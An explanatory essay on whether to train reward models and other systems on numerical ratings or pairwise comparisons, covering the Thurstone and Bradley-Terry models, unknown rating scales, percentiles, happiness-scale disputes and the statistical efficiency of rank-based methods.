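# Learning from Comparisons or from Scores When the Distribution of Labels Is Unknown

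## Ratings, comparisons and how a model learns from each

Many computer systems learn what counts as good from the judgements of people or AI models. A judge can score each item on its own or pick the better of two. Many people who build such systems prefer comparisons because scores, though they seem more informative, depend on how each judge uses the scale. The choice comes up wherever nobody can measure quality directly. Search engines learn from relevance grades or from pairs of results, reviewers score conference papers or rank them, and exam boards can mark essays or have teachers compare them two at a time.

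Much of the recent interest comes from language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback helped turn raw text predictors into chat assistants. In this method, a developer collects judgements of a model's answers and fits a *reward model* to them, which outputs a number for any answer. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that get high numbers. Lambert (2025) says in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the largest decision in gathering this data is whether to collect ratings or rankings. Developers commonly train on rankings.

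### Three answers, judged both ways

Suppose a chatbot writes three explanations of why the Moon has phases, and two teachers rate each one from 1 to 7.

| Answer | Teacher 1 | Teacher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: correct and clear | 7 | 4 |
| B: correct but rambling | 7 | 3 |
| C: blames the Earth's shadow | 5 | 1 |

Then each teacher sees the answers in pairs. Both prefer A to B, A to C and B to C.

The answers here are the *items* and the teachers are the *judges*. A *rating*, or score, is a number that a judge gives to a single item. A *comparison* records which of two items is better, but not by how much. Both are assumed to reflect a *latent value*, the quality of the answer itself, which nobody observes. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) formally defines a rating as a mapping from one item to a value in a fixed set, such as the whole numbers from 1 to 10, and a comparison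 as the assignment of one of three relations (better, worse, equal) to a pair.

The teachers chose the same order but agreed on hardly any of the ratings. Teacher 1 preferred A to B but gave both a 7 because the scale goes no higher.

### What to ask for and what to train on

Choosing between ratings and comparisons involves two decisions, though people often treat them as one. The first is *elicitation*, which is what the developer asks the judge to report. The second is the *loss*, which is the formula that measures how wrong the model is during training. *Pointwise training* fits the model to each item's label separately, while *pairwise training* fits it to give the better item in each pair the higher output.

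The two choices can differ because a developer can convert one kind of label into the other. Teacher 2's ratings yield three pairs, while Teacher 1's yield two pairs and a tie. Lambert describes such a conversion in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI judgements, where the highest-rated answer to a prompt is paired with a random lower-rated one. Comparisons can also be converted into scores. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a judge compares attempts at a software task two at a time, and a statistical model then turns the wins and losses into one number per attempt. A model's output can also take a different form from its training labels. *Think Before You Score* (2026) describes a reward model for visual generation that scores each candidate alone, although its training includes pairwise preferences.

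*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for collecting pointwise labels. If a judge marks which criteria each answer meets, it is possible to work out which answer scored higher, but not to recover the criteria that A met from "A beat B". This argument holds when the preference is defined as a difference in scores. It holds less clearly when a judge looks at two answers side by side, since the judge may notice something that the separate scores missed.

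There is decent evidence that ratings and comparisons of the same answers can differ. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated two answers from 1 to 5 and then chose between them. When both answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected ratings and comparisons of the same answers independently and converted the ratings into pairs. The two disagreed 58% of the time for humans and 59.4% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. These rates include more than full reversals, because the paper treated "equal" as a separate verdict and so counted a tie in the ratings and a slight preference in the comparison as a disagreement.

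The evidence on training is harder to interpret. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers, Wang and colleagues got 93.0% from ratings with a pointwise loss and 92.7% from comparisons with the best pairwise loss they trained from scratch. The scores are similar, but the two models differ in both how the labels were elicited and which loss was used. Their early experiments may be more informative, because the loss stayed pairwise and only the origin of the pairs changed. They remark that pairs derived from ratings were "comparatively lackluster" as training data for a pairwise model. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) examines when a pairwise loss provably helps.

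Cost also affects the choice between ratings and comparisons. Five answers need five ratings, but comparing every pair takes ten comparisons, and with eight answers it takes 28. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 AI ratings and $600 for 46,500 AI comparisons, with each pair shown in both orders.

### Learning from ratings

The usual pointwise loss is squared error. Write f(x) for the model's output on item x and y for the rating. Over N rated items the loss is

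L = (1/N) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Under squared error, an output of 5 for an answer rated 7 has a loss of 4, and an output of 6 has a loss of 1. If several judges rate the same item, the mean of their ratings gives the lowest loss, so the target for answer A is 5.5. Bansal and colleagues first rescale the ratings to run from 0 to 1. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, fit several ratings per answer (correctness, verbosity and so on) by squared error, then search for the weighting of them that puts the most pairs in the right order. Because that search uses comparisons, the final score can depend on them even when the model learned from ratings.

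The averaging is harmless when every judge rates every item, but it can mislead the model when the judges split the items between them. Suppose Teacher 1 rates only C and Teacher 2 rates only A. The model then learns a target of 5 for the wrong answer and 4 for the right one, although both teachers prefer the right one.

### Learning from comparisons

The mathematics of comparisons is much older than machine learning. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, set out to measure things that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. He started from the fact that someone who compares the same two specimens several times won't always prefer the same one. Thurstone supposed that each look at a specimen produces an impression that varies around a typical value, and that the judge prefers whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at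 that moment. The closer the two typical values are, the more often the preference will reverse, so the proportion of wins measures the distance between them.

If the scatter follows a normal curve, with the same standard deviation s for both items and no correlation between the two impressions, then

P(i beats j) = Φ((vᵢ − vⱼ) / (s√2))

where vᵢ and vⱼ are the latent values and Φ is the normal cumulative curve. The √2 is there because two noisy impressions enter each comparison. This is the *Thurstone model* in its simplest form, which Thurstone himself recommended only for "rather coarse scaling". His general law gives every item its own amount of scatter and lets the impressions correlate. It has 2n − 1 unknowns for n items, so it takes at least five items, with ten pairs between them, before there are enough equations to solve it.

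The *Bradley-Terry model* replaces the normal curve with the logistic one:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(vᵢ − vⱼ)))

If each item has a strength p = exp(v), this equals pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the model to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1928 for rating chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The two models differ only in their *link function*, the curve that turns a difference in value into a probability of winning. Hamilton and colleagues relate each link to a psychological account of how impressions form. The link is normal if an impression averages many small stimuli and, under fairly general conditions, logistic if it tracks the strongest of them. In practice the two models usually give very similar fits.

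If the Moon answers A, B and C have latent values of 2, 1 and 0, then under Bradley-Terry A beats B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. B beats C with the same probability, and A beats C with probability of about 0.88. The odds are about 2.7 to 1 for A over B and for B over C, and they multiply to give about 7.4 to 1 for A over C. A's *win rate*, the share of comparisons it wins against a stated set of opponents, is about 81% if it meets B and C equally often. If C were the only opponent, the win rate would be about 88%, although A itself would be unchanged.

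To train a model on comparisons, one makes the observed results as probable as possible. For a pair with winner w and loser l, the Bradley-Terry loss is

L = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−(f(w) − f(l))))]

averaged over all pairs. If the model puts the winner 1 point above the loser, the loss is 0.31. Equal outputs cost 0.69, and the winner 1 point below costs 1.31. Training therefore pushes the two outputs apart in the right direction, more strongly when the model has the order wrong. Judges who report a tie give this loss nothing to work with, and Bansal and colleagues drop such pairs. Many annotators also report how strongly they prefer an answer, but developers commonly reduce that to a winner and a loser before training.

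### Adding a constant changes nothing

The outputs enter the Bradley-Terry loss only as a difference. Values of 102, 101 and 100 predict the same wins as 2, 1 and 0, so we could not distinguish them with any number of comparisons. Statisticians call a quantity *identified* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it, and comparisons do not identify the zero point. Thurstone picked one specimen as the origin, and *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* re-centres its scores after every step of the fit. A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, so a different constant can be added to the outputs for each prompt without changing the loss. The loss therefore does not require a 3 for a physics explanation to mean the same thing as a 3 for a poem. With squared error, adding 100 to every output would make the loss enormous.

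Doubling every latent value, however, keeps the order but changes the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so that 0.73 becomes 0.88. The model therefore has a fixed unit, which is set by the noise. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) raises a philosophical doubt: if comparisons are the only access anyone has to quality, it is unclear whether a true numerical value exists beyond the order. This would not have troubled Thurstone much, because he thought the psychological scale "at best an artificial construct" and defined it as the spacing on which the scatter comes out normal.

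### What can be unknown about the labels

The usual argument for comparisons is that nobody knows the *label distribution*, meaning how labels vary across items, across judges and across repeated judgements of the same item. These are three separate unknowns, and a method can be robust to one but sensitive to another.

A developer rarely knows in advance how labels will be distributed over items. In the data of Bansal and colleagues, about 80% of answers got more than 4 out of 7. Human annotators gave a perfect 7 to a large share of the answers, while GPT-3.5-Turbo gave it to fewer than 5%. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) reports that an AI judge's ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 cluster between 5 and 7 unless the instructions discourage it. The Bradley-Terry loss has no term for the distribution of labels, but turning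 clustered ratings into pairs produces many ties.

Each judge also has a *reporting scale*, the increasing function that turns latent value into that judge's rating. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that annotators of aesthetic quality had mean scores from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and that the share of 1s and 5s in an annotator's ratings ranged from 10% to 81%. Such gaps could arise because some annotators saw better items, but *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) also found them when three annotators rated all the same outputs, with means of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. The ratings of any two of these annotators correlated at only 0.17 or 0.18, so they disagreed about much more than how to use the scale, and putting everyone on a common scale would not have produced a consensus.

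Comparisons have their clearest advantage over ratings when the reporting scale is unknown. A *monotone transformation*, such as squaring every rating, keeps the order of the numbers but may change the gaps between them, so it does not affect the judgment "A is better than B." A rating prompt has to define and anchor a scale so that numbers from separate sessions mean the same thing. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* points out that a comparison prompt never needs to do this.

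The remaining unknown is the noise in a single judgement, meaning how much the same judge's verdict would change if they saw the same item again. This noise can differ between items. In a companion paper, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone worked through a case in which one gap in value is 1.5 times as large as another, yet both produce 71% wins because impressions of the items across the wider gap vary more. Comparisons do not remove this noise. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models depend on it, since the occasional win by the weaker item is their only evidence of how far apart two items are, and each model assumes a particular curve for it. If the real noise follows some other curve, the model is *misspecified*, meaning that the data do not satisfy its assumptions, however many comparisons the judges make.

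## Why order survives an unknown rating scale

Suppose a judge gives one answer a 6 and another a 4, and nobody knows how that judge uses the scale. The gap of 2 points could be large or trivial, but the order still means something. The argument for this is short:

1. The judge's reporting scale is an increasing function g, so a better item gets a higher number.
2. An increasing function keeps order: if the two items have latent values a and b, then g(a) > g(b) exactly when a > b.
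3. Which item comes out ahead therefore doesn't depend on g.

The second line is the definition of "strictly increasing." The conclusion holds for every such function, so nobody has to estimate g or guess its shape. Statisticians call data *ordinal* when the values have a known order and nothing more, as defined in *Ordinal data, metadata, and models* (2021).

The first line could be false, though. The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that the judge's comparisons come from the same latent value as the ratings.

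### Ceilings, drift and judges without a private score

People seem to use higher numbers for more of the thing they are rating. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked people to show how far apart the points of a life-satisfaction scale felt to them, and found no evidence that anyone's scale ran backwards. But scales have a limited number of points and a top, so they are only weakly increasing, which means a better item never gets a lower number but may get the same one.

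A ceiling on the rating scale turns pairs into ties rather than reversing their order, as it did with Teacher 1's two 7s. In Vietnam's national school-leaving exam, 1,451 candidates got a perfect 10 in Economics and Law in 2025, so their marks can't show which of them was best. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the next year's exam was harder and only two candidates got a 10. Such ties are mostly a weakness of pairs derived from ratings.

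Drift is more troublesome because it can reverse a derived pair. *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) discusses how Ukrainians reported about the same life satisfaction in 2023 as in 2018, despite the Russian invasion. Prati and Senik think that people had changed what they meant by the numbers. Their method uses people's ratings of their own past. If someone said 6 five years ago but now rates that same period as an 8, the scale has probably moved, although the person may also be misremembering. The corrected ratings show that the war clearly lowered satisfaction. Prati and Senik concede that the raw ratings would look the same if people's feelings had adapted and the scale had not changed.

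If only the reporting scale of a judge of answers or essays has changed since Monday, a direct comparison made on Friday is unaffected, because the judge considers both items at once. But a change in the judge's taste can alter the comparisons as well as the scores.

A person's rating scale can change within weeks. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, had about 3,350 people rate things that should have the same answer for everyone, such as the darkness of a circle. Each person's answers looked roughly like the average person's answers, shifted up or down and stretched or squeezed. When people answered again after a median of seven weeks, nearly 90% of the variance in the stretch had persisted, but only about 50% of the variance in the shift. So a pair built from ratings given weeks apart, even by the same judge, may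 partly reflect how lenient the judge felt on each day.

The unstated assumption fails if a judge doesn't consult any private score. Imagine a judge who picks whichever answer is better on more of three criteria, and three answers that rank as follows:

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| E | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| F | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |

E beats D on clarity and brevity, F beats E on accuracy and brevity, and D beats F on accuracy and clarity. No set of values for the three answers can reproduce this cycle. The comparisons still don't depend on a reporting scale, since the judge never used one, but they no longer measure a single quantity. Bansal and colleagues found disagreements between ratings and comparisons of the same answers, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously, although noise and different treatment of ties could also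 cause such disagreements.

### An average that changes sides

Ratings contain order as well, so an unknown scale does no harm until someone does arithmetic with the numbers. Averaging is the usual way in. Take two items with three ratings each on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Ratings | Mean | Mean if 7 becomes 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Item B | 1, 6, 7 | 4.67 | 9 |

A has the higher mean on the original scale. If we relabel the top category as 20, B has the higher mean, even though the order of the ratings has not changed. But if we draw one rating of A and one of B at random, B's is higher two thirds of the time under either labelling, because its 6 and 7 are higher than A's ratings and its 1 is lower.

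Replacing the 7 with any number above 8, not just 20, gives B the higher mean. At 8 the means are equal. The order of the means can change because a mean depends on the sizes of the gaps between ratings. B's low rating is four points below A's, while its two high ratings are one and two points above, and whether the two gaps above outweigh the one below depends on the spacing of the scale.

Using only order protects against an unknown rating scale, and an analyst can do this with ratings too. The median of A is 5 and the median of B is 6, and B's median stays higher under any relabelling that preserves order. But order-based summaries measure something different from the mean. If the original numbers were the true values, A would be better on average, and the comparisons would still favour B.

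The marking scheme of the Vietnamese examination can produce a version of this reversal. Some questions contain four true-or-false statements, and getting 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of them right earns 0, 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 or 1.00 points. This is an increasing transformation of the number of correct statements, so it keeps candidates in order on any single question, but it can change the order of their totals. A candidate with three right in each of two questions has six correct statements and scores 1.00, while a candidate with four right in one question and one in the other has only five but scores 1.10. If each statement were worth 0.25 points, the first candidate would score higher, by 1.50 to 1.25.

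### Ratings from different judges

The argument at the start of this section was about one judge with one function g. Relabelling everybody's 7 as 20 also applied a single function to all the ratings. If judges have different functions, the choice of which ratings to compare matters a great deal.

Suppose the ratings of A and B above came from three judges. The first gave A 5 and B 1, the second gave 5 and 6, and the third gave 5 and 7. If we compare the two ratings within each judge, B wins two of the three comparisons. Now suppose the second judge is harsher and gives both items 3 points less, so A gets 2 and B gets 3. That judge still prefers B, so B still wins two of the three comparisons. But if we compare every rating of A with every rating of B, B's wins fall from six of nine to four, so one judge's harshness has shifted the majority from B to A.

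Judges may use a rating scale very differently even when each score has a written definition. In the 2007 MSOM student paper competition, a prize for research in operations management, 63 judges each evaluated three to five of the 58 papers. The organisers told judges what each score meant. A 7, for example, was the minimum standard for publication in leading journals. Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno (2021), in *Joint aggregation of cardinal and ordinal evaluations*, found that the judges had interpreted this scale very differently. One judge gave a paper a 9 for its contribution to the field and another gave it a 4.5, but both ranked it first among the papers they had read.

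Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno's main example compares two papers, 14 and 54, that each received a 5 for contribution. Paper 54's 5 came from a judge whose scores averaged 3.60 and who ranked it first of five papers. Paper 14's 5 came from a judge whose scores averaged 7.00 and who ranked it fourth of five. A program that converted these ratings into pairs across judges would record a tie. Paper 14 had a slightly higher average score, 5.6 against 5.5. The rankings favoured paper 54, which three of its four judges placed first, compared with three of five for paper 14. When Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno combined ratings and rankings in one calculation, paper 54 came out ahead.

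Rankings within a judge's batch seem to handle leniency better because they don't depend on the judge's scale, but they do depend on which other papers are in the batch. The two judges who gave those 5s read different papers. Perhaps the strict one had a weak batch, in which case first place out of five is less impressive than it looks. Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno considered a similar explanation for a paper that one judge ranked second and most of its other judges ranked last. They rejected it because the paper this judge ranked last had received three high evaluations from other judges.

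### A win rate is a percentile

That dependence has an exact form. Suppose an item of value y meets an opponent drawn at random from some population, and let F be the cumulative distribution of values in it, so that F(y) is the share of the population with a value of y or less. Suppose also that the better item always wins and that values are continuous, so ties have probability zero. The item wins whenever the opponent's value Y is below y, and therefore

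P(win) = P(Y < y) = F(y)

An item's win rate is its percentile. Applying an increasing function g to every value keeps the same opponents below the item, so its win rate doesn't change. *InfAlign* (2024) proves this for reward models. It replaces an answer's reward with the answer's percentile among the outputs of a reference language model, and shows that any strictly increasing transformation of the reward leaves this percentile unchanged. Two reward models that order all answers alike therefore become identical after this step, even if their original scores differ.

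Percentiles also remove the original distribution. Pick any share, say 30%. An item's percentile is at most 0.3 exactly when the item belongs to the bottom 30% of the population, and 30% of items do. The same holds for every other share:

P(F(Y) ≤ α) = α for every α between 0 and 1

Percentiles are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 even if the raw values are skewed, bunched in two clumps or full of extreme outliers. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), which trains language models on such percentiles, proves this result and calls it well known. This uniformity is probably the cleanest sense in which comparisons are robust to an unknown distribution of values over items.

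Some uses of a reward model need only the percentiles of its scores. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that a language model's win rate against a reference model depends on the reward only through these percentiles. Best-of-N selection generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, and *Whether or Where?* (2026) points out that this uses only the ranking of the scores. It also shows that the winner's percentile follows a Beta(N, 1) distribution, whose mean is N/(N + 1). The best of four answers is therefore at the 80th percentile on average, whatever the scale of the scores.

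Win rates are no longer uniformly distributed when items tie. If 40% of items have a rating of 7 and none is rated higher, those items all have a win rate of 0.8, counting a tie as half a win, and no item has any other win rate between 0.6 and 1. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* restores uniformity by giving each tied item a random position within the interval that the tied items occupy. This makes proofs easier but adds no information about which of the tied items is better.

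A percentile estimated from a few opponents is also imprecise near the top. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of an answer at the 99th percentile. With 30 sampled opponents, there is about a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) that none of them is better, which makes the answer look like the best possible one.

For win rate to equal percentile, the better item must also win every time. With noisy judges, it doesn't. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the best of the three Moon answers won only 81% of its comparisons. A noisy win rate still doesn't depend on how anyone would have used a rating scale, but it does depend on how far apart the latent values are compared with the noise.

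Percentiles can add information to raw exam marks. Nguyen and colleagues report that a mark of 6.00 in Economics and Law beat 7.99% of candidates in 2025 and 74.22% in 2026. Comparing only the raw marks would miss this difference. If the 2026 paper was harder and lowered everyone's mark without changing their order, percentiles correct for that completely. But percentiles can't distinguish a harder paper from a weaker group of candidates, since both would raise the percentile of a 6.00.

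A percentile also requires the item and its opponents to be scored on the same scale. On the 2025 History paper, the language model Qwen3.5-27B reached the 90th percentile when it got proportional credit for each correct statement, but the human candidates had been marked under the stricter official scheme. Under that scheme, the same answers put the model at the 77th percentile.

### How much does averaging ordinal ratings matter?

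Researchers have argued for decades about whether to average ratings that may only be ordinal, and the sharpest recent debate is about happiness surveys. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *the comparability of subjective scales*, averages are comparable only if each person's reporting function is linear, so that every step means an equal change in feeling, and the numbers mean the same thing across people and over time.

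Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that survey answers alone are almost never enough to tell which of two groups is happier on average. Items A and B show the basic problem. A third of B's ratings are 4 or lower, compared with none of A's, which favours A. But only a third of B's ratings are 5 or lower, compared with all of A's, which favours B. When the cumulative shares cross like this, some relabelling will reverse the order of the means. No relabelling could do so if the same item had the smaller cumulative share at every point where the shares differed. Bond and Lang think real data are unlikely ever to meet the conditions for such an unambiguous ranking.

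One might hope to escape by modelling the feelings behind the answers. The *ordered probit* model supposes that happiness follows a normal curve within each group and that people's answers slice this curve into categories. But nothing in the answers says that happiness itself is normal, rather than some increasing function of a normal variable. If H is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

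mean of exp(H) = exp(μ + σ²/2)

Suppose H has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in one group, and a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5 in another. If H measures happiness, the first group is happier. If exp(H) measures happiness, the means are about 4.5 and 6.9, so the second group is happier. Bond and Lang show that a transformation from this family can reverse the ranking unless the two variances are equal. They reversed standard results in nine areas of happiness research with transformations they considered plausible. The accompanying empirical results, also titled *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, include the U-shaped relation between happiness and age and the effects of marriage, children and disability.

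Psychologists have a similar dispute about Likert items, which offer a row of ordered answers such as "disagree" to "agree". In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) looked at articles in three leading psychology journals that mentioned such items, and found that every article that analysed ordinal data had treated the numbers as equally spaced measurements. They show that this can produce false effects, miss real ones, and put two means in the wrong order. Averaging several items doesn't fix these problems. They recommend ordered probit instead, which fits the distribution of answers better, but Bond and Lang's objection applies to that model too.

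Defenders of numerical ratings mostly reply with evidence about behaviour. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) uses several decades of data following the same people in Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia to test whether satisfaction with a home, partner, job or health predicted a move, a separation, a resignation or a hospital visit in the following year. In nine of twelve cases, a single satisfaction number predicted these events better than a set of economic and social variables that included income, education and family size. Some of the margins were tiny. For moving house in Germany, satisfaction explained 0.091 of the variance and the other variables explained 0.089. The relation between satisfaction and later action was also close to a straight line.

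A line relating ratings to actions, whatever its shape, is weaker evidence about the reporting scale than it seems, because it combines two functions, one from feelings to ratings and one from feelings to actions. Both could be curved in ways that cancel out. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) makes the same point about income and reported happiness, and proposes using response times as extra evidence. People tend to answer faster when their feelings are far from the boundary between two answers, so response times give information about the distribution of feelings that the answers alone do not.

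Kaiser and Lepinteur measured how uneven people's rating scales are in practice and examined how much unevenness it takes to overturn a result. Their measure runs from 0, when all steps on the scale are equal, to 1, when a single step covers the entire scale. On the life-satisfaction scale, unevenness averaged about 0.17 among people in the United States and the United Kingdom, and very few people exceeded 0.5.

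On this measure, relabelling a 7 as a 20 in the example above scores 0.68, which is more extreme than almost anyone's real scale. Relabelling it as an 8, which makes the two means equal, scores only 0.14. Ordinary unevenness would therefore be enough to reverse that example, but it has just three ratings per item and a small difference between the means.

Published findings are more robust. Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced 73 economics papers on wellbeing, with more than 28,000 estimated effects. About 60% of these effects could change sign under some increasing transformation, but only 25% could do so at the degree of unevenness that people typically showed. Statistically significant effects (at the 5% level) that the papers' conclusions rested on almost never changed sign under such transformations. Ratios were much less robust. For instance, the estimated income needed to compensate for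 unemployment varied substantially even with mild unevenness.

I find this fairly reassuring about the direction of a large difference in average ratings, but much less so about its size. It also assumes that everyone uses the rating scale in the same way. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) notes that Bond and Lang's reversals start from the same assumption. However, Bond and Lang's own tests consistently rejected a common reporting function. The paper prize also had this problem, because a strict judge's 5 would not have equaled a lenient judge's 5 even if the scale had been evenly spaced.

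## Training on skewed and heavy-tailed scores

Even when every judge uses the same scale, a few extreme scores can dominate what a model learns. Pairwise training limits their influence, and a developer can use it without collecting new judgements by turning existing scores into pairs. This section therefore compares how a pairwise loss and a score-based loss behave on the same labels.

### What squared error needs

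People often say that squared error assumes normally distributed labels. It doesn't. For any label Y with a finite variance and any output c,

E[(Y − c)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − c)²

Only the last term depends on c, and it is zero when c equals the mean. This holds separately for each input, so a model trained with squared error estimates the *conditional mean*, the average label of items with the same features. The labels can be skewed, bunched or split into two clumps without violating any assumption, as in a dataset where 80% of answers score above 4 out of 7.

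The confusion probably comes from the case where labels are normally distributed around their mean with constant spread. Minimising squared error is then the same as maximising likelihood, and in large samples no other method makes better use of the data. With heavy-tailed noise, where extreme values are much more common than under a normal curve, minimising squared error still estimates the mean but needs more labels to get close to it. With skewed noise, the mean may not be what the developer wants.

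Suppose five judges can give an answer as many points as they like:

| | Points from judges 1 to 5 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer G | 9, 10, 10, 11, 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Answer H | 6, 7, 7, 8, 102 | 26 | 7 |

Four of the five judges prefer G, but H has the higher mean because of one label. Without the fifth judge, H's mean would be 7.

The slope of the loss determines how strongly each label pulls on the model's output. For squared error the slope is 2(c − y), so if the model's output for H is 7, the label of 102 has a pull of 190 and the label of 8 has a pull of 2. For the Bradley-Terry loss, the pull is one minus the probability that the model gave to the actual winner. This is never more than 1, so the fifth judge's verdict has a limited effect, however large the score behind it. The loss on the five comparisons is lowest when G's output is 1.39 above H's, the logarithm of the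 4-to-1 odds.

This is an improvement if the 102 was a typing error, because the pairwise loss then avoids a serious mistake. But if H saved the fifth judge a week of work, it may be right to favour H, as the mean does, and the comparisons have lost the most important fact in the table.

Ordinary rating scales limit the problem, since no two labels on a scale from 1 to 7 can be more than 6 points apart. Heavy tails are more likely in open-ended numbers, such as upvotes, viewing time or the outputs of another model. Reward models trained on comparisons can also produce heavy-tailed scores. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang et al.) reports that its best Bradley-Terry model gave rewards from −33.50 to 2.65 to the answers in RewardBench. The outputs of its regression model typically stayed between 0 and 4, the range of the training labels.

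Skew alone doesn't put items in the wrong order. Suppose each score is exp(v + normal noise). If the noise has the same spread for every item, the mean score rises with v, so a model trained with squared error would learn the right order, though it might need many labels. If the spread differs between items, the order of the means can reverse, as it did in the happiness example with exp(H).

Shen, Jiao and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Nonparametric Regression with Deep Neural Networks*, trained neural networks to recover four known curves from labels with heavy-tailed noise. Four fifths of the noise came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the rest from one with a standard deviation of 100. The noise had a mean of zero and a finite variance, so the true curves still minimized expected squared error, but networks trained with squared error failed to recover them.

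Other pointwise losses worked well on the same labels. The gradient of *absolute error*, |f(x) − y|, has the same size at every distance, and the median minimizes the loss. The *Huber loss*, which is quadratic for small errors and linear beyond a chosen threshold, worked best in this example. With a threshold of 2 points, it would put H at 7.5 and G at 10. Squared error is therefore unusually sensitive to labels like these, and outperforming it is only weak evidence that pairwise training is better than training on scores in general.

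### What it costs to keep only the order

Statisticians worked out how much information is lost by discarding magnitudes long before anyone trained a reward model. Suppose we want to know whether one group of items tends to score higher than another. The t-test compares the groups' mean scores, while the Wilcoxon rank test uses only the order of the scores. Breheny's *Relative efficiency* gives an equivalent form of the Wilcoxon test, which takes every pair with one item from each group and counts how often the item from the second group scores higher.

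The *relative efficiency* of two tests compares how many observations they need for the same chance of detecting a difference. If the rank test has an efficiency of 2, it needs half as many scores as the t-test. For large samples and small differences, Breheny's expressions for the two tests give

efficiency = 12 σ² (∫ f(x)² dx)²

where f is the density of the scores within a group and σ is their standard deviation. For a normal curve the integral is 1/(2σ√π), so the efficiency is 3/π, or about 0.955.

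| Shape of the scores | Efficiency of the rank test relative to the t-test |
|---|---|
| Upside-down parabola | 0.864 |
| Normal | 0.955 |
| Uniform | 1 |
| Double exponential | 1.5 |
| Exponential | 3 |
| Cauchy | infinite |

The double exponential has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal curve. The Cauchy distribution has tails so heavy that its variance is infinite. Hodges and Lehmann (1956), in *The Efficiency of Some Nonparametric Competitors of the t-Test*, proved that the efficiency of ranks never falls below 0.864. Hallin, Swan and Verdebout (2013), in *On Hodges and Lehmann's "6/π result"*, explain that the parabolic distribution reaches this bound and that efficiency has no upper limit. Using ranks therefore wastes at most 13.6% of the observations and may save far more. For the noise that Shen and colleagues used, the formula gives an efficiency of about 800.

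This apparently very favourable trade-off assumes a *location shift*, where one group's scores follow some distribution F(x) and the other's follow F(x − θ), the same shape moved along by θ. The mean, the median and the win rate are then all higher for the same group, so it makes sense to compare how many ratings each test needs to detect the difference. Without that assumption, the tests may be measuring different things. The ratings of items A and B in the previous section had different shapes, so A had the higher mean while B won more pairs. Collecting more ratings from the same distributions wouldn't have made the two methods agree.

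The rank test's 95.5% efficiency comes from comparing every score in one group with every score in the other, so it doesn't mean that one comparison contains 95.5% of the information in a score. With 100 scores in each group, the test uses all 10,000 pairs. If each score could appear in only one pair, there would be 100 pairs, and the efficiency for normal data would fall to 2/π, or about 0.64. In *On the Asymptotic Efficiency of Certain Nonparametric Two-Sample Tests*, Mood found the same 64% efficiency for a test based on medians. A developer who turns ratings of several answers to a prompt into just one training pair, as people often do with UltraFeedback, is probably losing much more than 4.5% of the information.

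Some of this theory extends to models that predict scores from features. Hallin and colleagues note that the 0.864 bound covers regression with independent noise. *Regression of ranked responses when raw responses are censored* (2016) points out that classical rank regression ranks the residuals, the differences between the scores and the model's predictions. Computing residuals requires scores on a scale where subtraction makes sense, so rank regression helps with heavy tails but not with an unknown reporting scale.

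A method that the econometrician Aaron Han proposed in 1987 is closer to pairwise training. It chooses the model's weights so that the predictions put as many pairs as possible in the same order as the labels. According to *Statistical Inference on Transformation Models* (2013), Han's method converges to the right weights under some regularity conditions if each label is an unknown increasing function of a weighted sum of features plus noise. The noise can have any distribution as long as it is independent of the features. The method recovers the weights only up to an overall scale factor, since doubling every weight leaves the order of the predictions unchanged.

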